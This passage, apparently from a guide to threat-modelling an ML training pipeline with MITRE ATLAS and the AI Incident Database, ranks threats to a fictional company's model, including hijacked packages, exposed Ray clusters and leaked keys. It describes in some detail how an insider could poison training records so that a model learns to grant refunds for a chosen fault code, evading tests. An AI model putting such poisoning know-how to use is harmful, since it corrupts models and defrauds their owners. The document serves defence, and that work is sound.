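ATLAS has only 68 cases, so Calder's engineers can read every description in an afternoon, then read the steps of any case that looks relevant. This is safer than searching by technique, which misses some pipeline attacks. The maturity filter on MITRE's website can't replace the reading either, because it uses grades given to techniques, and the engineers need to grade particular cases.

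For software, the engineers run the lock file through a vulnerability scanner and compare the results with CISA's list of exploited flaws. In the AI Incident Database, they should search the text of the entries rather than filter by optional fields such as the attacker's intent or the phase of development. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in these fields inconsistently, so a filter could miss a relevant case.

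A few entries contain details that software can match directly. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes, or checksums, of four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, and a network address connected with them. Calder can compare its downloaded model with the hashes and search its firewall logs for the address. A match would be alarming, but the absence of one means very little, because changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. Fuzzy hashing, which the same review discusses, can recognise a slightly altered copy, but only if someone has already identified the original as malicious.

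An entry's grade also needs checking. MITRE labels the Clearview AI case an incident, and Calder keeps that label, but the engineers note that the intruders were security researchers. The case shows that the attack route works against a target that hasn't consented, but it is weaker evidence that criminals use that route.

### Testing the preconditions

The torchtriton attack can't happen at Calder, although it is well documented and had victims. It needed an installer that searched two package indexes for the same name. Calder uses the stable version of PyTorch and installs everything from PyPI alone.

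Malicious packages still belong on the list. In the LiteLLM compromise, attackers published harmful versions of the genuine library, so a victim only had to install the new release. Calder's lock file fixes the version of every package, but an automated job updates the file each Sunday and nobody reviews the changes, so that precondition holds. Making the job wait a week before it accepts a release would help a good deal. The false torchtriton package was available for about five days before PyTorch announced the problem, so a week's delay would have avoided it. The engineers would still need a way to install urgent security fixes sooner.

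In ShadowRay, attackers found Ray clusters on the open internet. Outsiders can't reach Calder's cluster that way, but the 45 people who can submit jobs don't need a password, and Calder runs every job under the same account, so an intruder on any of their laptops could take the training job's keys. Calder also runs a version of Ray older than 2.52.0, so a malicious web page could reach the cluster through an engineer's browser. The scanner reports the browser flaw but may not report the missing password, because Ray's maintainer disputes that the missing password is a flaw.

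Clearview's storage keys were in a code repository that strangers could join. Calder's repository doesn't allow that, but a search of it turns up a three-year-old key that still opens the complaint records. All 40 developers can see the key, so the asset list's figure of 6 accounts was wrong.

The program that downloads the base model uses an old address. A start-up published the model there and later transferred it to a larger company, and Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location. If the start-up deleted its account, an attacker could claim the old name and override the redirect, as MITRE explains in the case on namespace reuse. The account still exists, so Calder is safe for now, but Calder can't control whether it stays open.

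No incident in ATLAS involves tampering with a company's private stored training data, so the engineers have to work out the preconditions of that attack themselves. The attacker needs write access to the exported records, a training job that uses them unchecked, and a way to profit. All three conditions hold at Calder. Someone with one of the 23 accounts could pick a few hundred old complaints that mention a particular fault code and change the decisions on them from refusal to refund. The next model would probably learn to propose refunds for that code, and accomplices could then submit complaints that mention it.

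Calder's tests might well miss this. The company checks each new model against a tenth of the records, taken from the same folder, so some of the altered decisions would be among the supposedly correct answers.

### Ranking the threats

| Rank | Threat | Best evidence | Grade | What it establishes | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hijacked release of a genuine package steals keys | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Incident | Attackers have put credential-stealing code into a popular AI library | Delay new releases by a week; give training jobs keys that expire within hours |
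| 2 | Someone alters training records in the object store | Azure service (CS0010) | Exercise; no recorded incident | Intruders with a valid account can find and copy training data, but the testers didn't change any | Let only the export job write; keep old versions; store test records elsewhere |
| 3 | An intruder runs code on the shared cluster | ShadowRay (CS0023); CVE-2025-62593 | Incident; exploited vulnerability | Attackers look for Ray clusters and can use them for months | Upgrade Ray; require a login; give each team its own account |
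| 4 | A thief copies complaint records with a leaked key | Clearview AI (CS0006) | Incident | Keys in a code repository can open a company's storage | Revoke the old key; scan the repository for others |
| 5 | An attacker replaces the base model at its old address | Namespace reuse (CS0065) | Exercise | Two cloud services deployed replacement models, which ran the researchers' code | Keep an internal copy of one exact version |
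| None | A public package takes the name of a private one | torchtriton (CS0015) | Incident | The attack worked on people who installed PyTorch's nightly build | None; check again if Calder adds a second package source |

Calder ranks hijacked packages first because an attacker could get in through any of 214 projects, then sell the training job's keys or use them to open the object store.

Altered records come second, although no such incident has been recorded. The attacker would need to know how Calder trains its model, so an insider or a contractor is the most likely culprit. But the attacker would make money, the scheme could run for months, and undoing it would mean finding the altered records and retraining every model trained on them. The sabotage at ByteDance suggests that insiders sometimes interfere with training, although that attack probably involved code.

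Theft of records ranks lower than it would at many companies because Calder has already removed the names and payment details, so a thief would have little to sell.

Ranking the threats by the number of ATLAS incidents would give a very different order. ATLAS has no pipeline incident like either of Calder's top two threats, but it has one of dependency confusion, which can't happen at Calder. Calder's ranking is still a judgement, and another team could reasonably swap the second and third threats.

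Calder doesn't have to work through the threats in ranked order, either. Saving a copy of the base model takes a few minutes, so Calder should do it immediately even though the threat it addresses ranks fifth.

The control for altered records needs more effort. MITRE recommends dataset provenance, a history of where a dataset came from and every change to it. It also recommends an AI bill of materials, a full list of what went into building a model. Neither would stop somebody with a valid account from altering records, but with both, Calder could work out which records to restore and which models to retrain. None of these measures would detect a support worker entering false decisions from the start, so Calder would also have to look for unusual patterns of refunds.

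Calder records the ATLAS release it used (2026.07) and the date of each database search. The dates in MITRE's file show which records are new or revised, so Calder doesn't have to reread all of ATLAS every month. In July 2026, MITRE added only five case studies and revised four. A full search twice a year, with a quick look at each monthly release, would probably be enough. A new base model or a move to a different cluster also calls for a new search.

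### What zero entries mean

None of the 18 ATLAS incidents involves tampering with private stored training data, but this doesn't show that the threat is small. Using the incident count to put a statistical upper limit on the threat requires an assumption that ATLAS doesn't meet.

Suppose the 18 incidents were a random sample of all attacks on AI systems, and let p be the share of attacks that involve this kind of tampering. A randomly chosen attack avoids it with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n attacks contains no cases of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

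(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 18 incidents it gives 3/18, or 16.7 per cent, while the exact answer is 15.3 per cent. The approximation is poor for very small samples. For the six compromises looked up in ATLAS earlier, it gives 50 per cent instead of the exact 39.

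So if the sample were random, Calder could be fairly confident that no more than about a sixth of attacks on AI systems involve tampering with stored training data. Calder still wouldn't know its own risk. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines a threat as a potential source of harm, and risk as the likelihood that a threat will succeed together with the severity of the result. Calder can't work out that likelihood from a share of attacks without also knowing how many attacks there are and how many companies could have been the target.

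If attackers successfully hit 60 of 1,000 companies that train models in a year, and a sixth of those attacks involve tampering with training data, then 10 companies have their data tampered with, or 1 in 100. If attackers hit 600, the figure is 100 companies, or 1 in 10. The risk is ten times higher in the second case, even though the bound on the share is the same. Calder's own risk could be higher or lower than these averages, depending on factors such as its 23 write accounts.

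The sample isn't random, either, so the bound applies at best to incidents that become known and get into ATLAS in the same way as these 18. If the catalog kept growing under the same conditions, tampering with stored data would probably make up no more than a sixth of its incidents, but it could still make up half of the attacks that happen.

Using all 68 cases would lower the bound to 4.4 per cent, but that bound would be even less informative because 50 of the cases are exercises.

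A better way to interpret a zero is to ask whether the catalog would contain the attack if it had happened to ten companies. If the attack were a malicious package on PyPI, one of the ten would probably have noticed and reported it, and a package advisory would probably exist. The absence of an advisory for a particular package is therefore some evidence that the package isn't malicious. If the attack altered refund decisions, quite possibly none of the ten would have noticed, so Calder should write "no recorded incident found" beside that threat and leave the ranking unchanged.

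Calder can also test its exposure directly. An engineer could alter fifty records in a copy of the pipeline and see whether anyone notices before the model passes its tests. MITRE recommends running destructive tests in isolated environments and removing any modified data afterwards. If nobody noticed the altered records, that would be better evidence of Calder's exposure than catalog entries are.

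### Common errors

Somebody reviewing a finished threat model can often tell how its author misused the catalogs.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using catalog shares as likelihoods | The likelihood column contains figures such as "22%", or prompt injection is the top threat to a training cluster |
| Treating exercises as incidents | The words "attackers have" appear beside a case in which the only actor was a security company |
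| Counting one event twice | torchtriton has separate rows for its ATLAS and AVID numbers |
| Treating zero entries as safety | Data tampering has the note "low, no known cases", or no row at all |
| Copying a case without checking its preconditions | The company plans to protect something it doesn't have, such as a private package index |
| Dismissing a threat because one case doesn't fit | Malicious packages are "not applicable", for a reason that concerns only dependency confusion |
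| Using a test's success rate as the chance of an attack | A likelihood is oddly precise and matches a red team's results |
| Leaving out the release | A reader can't tell whether a missing case is new or the author overlooked it |

An attack success rate is easy to mistake for the likelihood of an attack because the number looks scientific. Red teams that test language models often report this rate, which is the proportion of hostile inputs that make the model misbehave. Srivastava and colleagues warn that it applies to one test session and may not be reproducible. A more basic problem for a threat model is that the rate measures how often an attack works once somebody tries it, so an attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may still be one that nobody has a reason to attempt.

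Dismissing a threat too quickly is probably the most dangerous of these errors, because nobody looks again at a row marked "not applicable". A reviewer will notice a pointless control, since somebody has to pay for it.

### Published guidance, and whether ATLAS helps

MITRE's July 2026 advice on AI red teams includes instructions for building a threat model. The team first draws a diagram of the system, including its data flows, outside services and trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass between parties that trust each other to different degrees. The diagram should also mark where someone could access the system during training. The team then describes the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints, and searches ATLAS for techniques such an attacker might use.

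This procedure is close to Calder's, which also starts with the system and brings in ATLAS later. MITRE doesn't explain how to estimate likelihood, so Calder used exposure and the attacker's gain. MITRE wants the team to report any gaps in the threat model that the tests reveal, which is sensible because an untested threat model can stay wrong for years.

ATLAS also lists mitigations, and MITRE tags each one with the phases of development it applies to. Seven of the fourteen mitigations numbered M0023 to M0036 are tagged only for deployment or monitoring, so a team working on a training pipeline can set those aside at first. The tags are a rough guide. One mitigation, on separating the components of AI agents, is tagged for "Business and Data Understanding", the earliest phase, although its description covers only agents and their tools.

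There is little evidence that using the catalogs produces better threat models. Krawczyk and colleagues call ATLAS and the AI Incident Database "the most mature and reliable" of the sources they reviewed, but describe current sources in general as incomplete. They expect a good knowledge base to help security tools scan models before deployment and compare suspicious behaviour with past incidents. That is plausible, but they don't compare defenders who use ATLAS with defenders who don't. MITRE's advice doesn't include such a comparison either.

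A fair test would give several teams the same pipeline and let only half of them use ATLAS. A red team would then attack the pipeline, and the researchers would check which threat models had anticipated the attacks. They would also have to count wasted effort, because a catalog with so many cases about agents could easily distract a team whose real problem is an old storage key. The test would be expensive, since manual red teaming needs skilled people and a lot of time, as Srivastava and colleagues point out. It would also need a third group that received only a plain checklist of assets and access rights, because much of what Calder learned came from listing who could change its records, which it could have done without any catalog.
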